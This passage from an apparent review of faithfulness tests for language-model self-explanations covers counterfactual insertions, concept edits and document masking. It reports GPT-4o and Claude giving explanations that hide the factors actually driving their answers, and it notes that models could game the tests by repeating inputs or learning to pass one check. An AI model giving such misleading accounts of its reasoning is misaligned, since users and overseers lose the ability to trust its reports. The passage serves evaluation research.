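The correlational counterfactual test (CCT) is the correlation between this distance and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. Because a mention is either present or absent, the formula reduces to

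CCT = [(mean TVD if mentioned − mean TVD if not) / standard deviation of TVD] × √(share mentioned × share not mentioned)

A value of 0 means mentions carry no information about effects, and the maximum is 1. Four invented insertions for a two-class model show how the tests differ.

| Insertion | Probability before | Probability after | Label changes | TVD | Mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.51 | yes | 0.02 | no |
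| B | 0.01 | 0.49 | no | 0.48 | yes |
| C | 0.30 | 0.80 | yes | 0.50 | yes |
| D | 0.20 | 0.20 | no | 0.00 | no |

The flip test counts only A and C. The explanation omits A, so the unfaithfulness is 50%. But the CCT is 0.999, because the explanations mention the two insertions with large effects and omit the two with little or no effect. If the model repeated every input in full, the flip test would give a perfect 0%. The CCT would be undefined, because a correlation can't be computed unless the explanations leave out some insertions.

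Siegel and colleagues tested Llama 2 models on e-SNLI, ComVE and ECQA, a set of multiple-choice questions with long explanations. The models saw 20 examples with explanations, then gave their own answers and explanations. The results below are for the 70-billion-parameter model when it answered before explaining. Unfaithfulness here is a share of only the insertions that changed the label, unlike in the T5 rates above.

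| Dataset | Unfaithfulness by flips | CCT |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| ECQA | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| ComVE | 70.0% | 0.172 |

The ECQA explanations are the least informative by the CCT, although they look the most faithful when only answer flips are counted. They repeat so much of the question that they mention inserted words whether or not those words had an effect. Larger models generally did better. On e-SNLI, the CCT rose from 0.245 for the smallest model to 0.411 for the largest. The search for a matching word misses synonyms and counts mentions that play no part in the reasoning.

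With text-only access, a tester would have to estimate the probabilities by repeated sampling. Siegel and colleagues kept about 16 insertions per text, so sampling 50 answers for the original and each altered version would take about 850 calls. Sampling noise would also make insertions that have no effect appear to have one. If the model gives two answers equally often and an insertion changes nothing, 50 answers before and 50 after still produce an average TVD of about 0.08. This noise tends to pull the CCT towards zero, which makes a model look less faithful than it is.

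### Comparing whole concepts

Single adjectives are rarely what people want to know about. Matton and colleagues ask whether an explanation names the concepts that influenced the answer, such as a person's wealth or a patient's symptoms. Their method is meant for models that return only sampled answers:

1. A second language model, GPT-4o in their experiments, lists the concepts in a question.
2. It rewrites the question with one concept removed or given another value, and leaves the rest alone.
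3. The model under test answers and explains each version 50 times.
4. GPT-4o reads the explanations and records which concepts they present as reasons.

Each concept c then gets two numbers:

effect(c) = average over the changed versions of KL(answers to changed question ‖ answers to original)

mentions(c) = share of explanations, over the original and changed versions, that give c as a reason

The faithfulness of the explanations is the correlation, over all concepts in the question, between each concept's effect on the answers and how often the explanations cite it as an influence. The effect is measured as a KL divergence. An estimate from fifty answers is noisy, and it would be infinite if an answer appeared only after the question was changed. Matton and colleagues therefore fit one statistical model to the whole dataset, assuming that similar concepts have effects of similar size.

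In one question, a rich man and a low-income man help at a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with measurements while the rich man checks the oven, and the model has to say who is generally incompetent. The table shows GPT-4o's results.

| Concept | Effect | Mentions |
|---|---|---|
| What the men were doing | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| What they had signed up for | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| How wealthy they were | 0.64 | 0.00 |

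When the question included information about wealth, GPT-4o almost always answered "undetermined" and explained that the men's actions were ambiguous. Without that information, it often chose the man who asked for help, although his action was just as ambiguous. Matton and colleagues attribute the difference to safety training, which makes models avoid judging people by social group. The caution may be welcome, but GPT-4o's explanation didn't mention that the information about wealth had affected its answer.

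The correlation between the two columns is −0.50. The statistical model moves this estimate towards the results for other questions, giving −0.34 with an interval from −0.92 to 0.28. Three concepts are too few for a precise score, so the individual effects are more informative than the summary.

The overall scores come from 30 questions per dataset, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Questions | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
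|---|---|---|---|
| Social bias | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) |
| Medical exams | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

GPT-3.5 scored highest on both, but the intervals overlap so much that the order could easily change with other questions. Its higher score doesn't make it safer either, since its explanations hid social bias more often, while GPT-4o's more often hid the effect of safety training.

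The problem extends beyond sensitive subjects to medical questions. In a case about a young woman who had collapsed, her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer, at 0.32. Claude's explanations never mentioned it, though they always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

The method depends on clean edits, and GPT-4o sometimes made mistakes in them. Concepts that tend to occur together are a problem even when the edits are correct. If a question gives both a person's job and their income, removing the income may change the answer little because the job still suggests the income. Redundant words cause the same problem. Matton and colleagues propose changing several concepts at once.

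### Necessary and sufficient parts of a document

When the answer should come from a document, testing can take much less computation. Fragkathoulas and Chlapanis (2024), in *Local Explanations and Self-Explanations for Assessing Faithfulness in black-box LLMs*, ask the model for an answer and the keywords that helped it. They split the document into three parts and give the model each part alone. A part is sufficient if the answer is still correct. They divide each sufficient part into five groups of words and mask one group at a time. A group is necessary if the answer becomes wrong without it.

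The score for a sufficient part s is

½ × [1 if some keyword lies in s, otherwise 0] + ½ × [share of the necessary groups in s that contain a keyword]

and the document gets the score of its best part. The paper gives the cost as 16 calls whatever the length of the document. That count seems to omit the three calls that test the parts, so the maximum is 19.

The test used questions that GPT-4o couldn't answer without the document, which deals with the problem of knowledge from training. With the document, GPT-4o answered 227 of 311 questions correctly, and the procedure found both a sufficient part and a necessary group for 149 of those. GPT-3.5 answered 224 correctly, and the procedure found both for 100. Some failures are expected, since an answer that combines facts from two parts has no sufficient part, and there may be no necessary group when a fact appears twice within one part.

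On the 62 questions where the procedure worked for both models, GPT-4o scored 0.691 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.653. Fragkathoulas and Chlapanis call the results preliminary and see a sign of progress in the newer model, but a gap of 0.04 on 62 questions is weak evidence for that. A model could also score 1 by listing every word of the document as a keyword, the same loophole that Siegel and colleagues found in the flip test. Subtracting the score of an equally long list of random words would correct for this.

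### Newer work with the same tests

The most recent models in these experiments, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024, and their scores may not hold for 2026 models. The tests are still in use. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) uses prompts with redacted words and the answer "unknown", much like those of Madsen and colleagues. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) studies the edits that models write to reverse their own answers. It cites a 2025 paper whose title describes such explanations as unreliable, which is consistent with the uneven results for Llama 2.

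Madsen and colleagues suggested training a model to give one type of faithful explanation and testing whether the other types improve too. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) studies training with the same three types. Testing on a type left out of training is important because a model could learn to pass one check without getting better at describing its own behaviour.

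*Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) has models revise their explanations and measures the result with the counterfactual test, using 20 insertions per text. Revision can make an explanation longer, and a longer explanation is more likely to mention an inserted word by chance. A drop in unfaithfulness is therefore more convincing if the explanations stay the same length, or if they also mention fewer of the insertions that had no effect.
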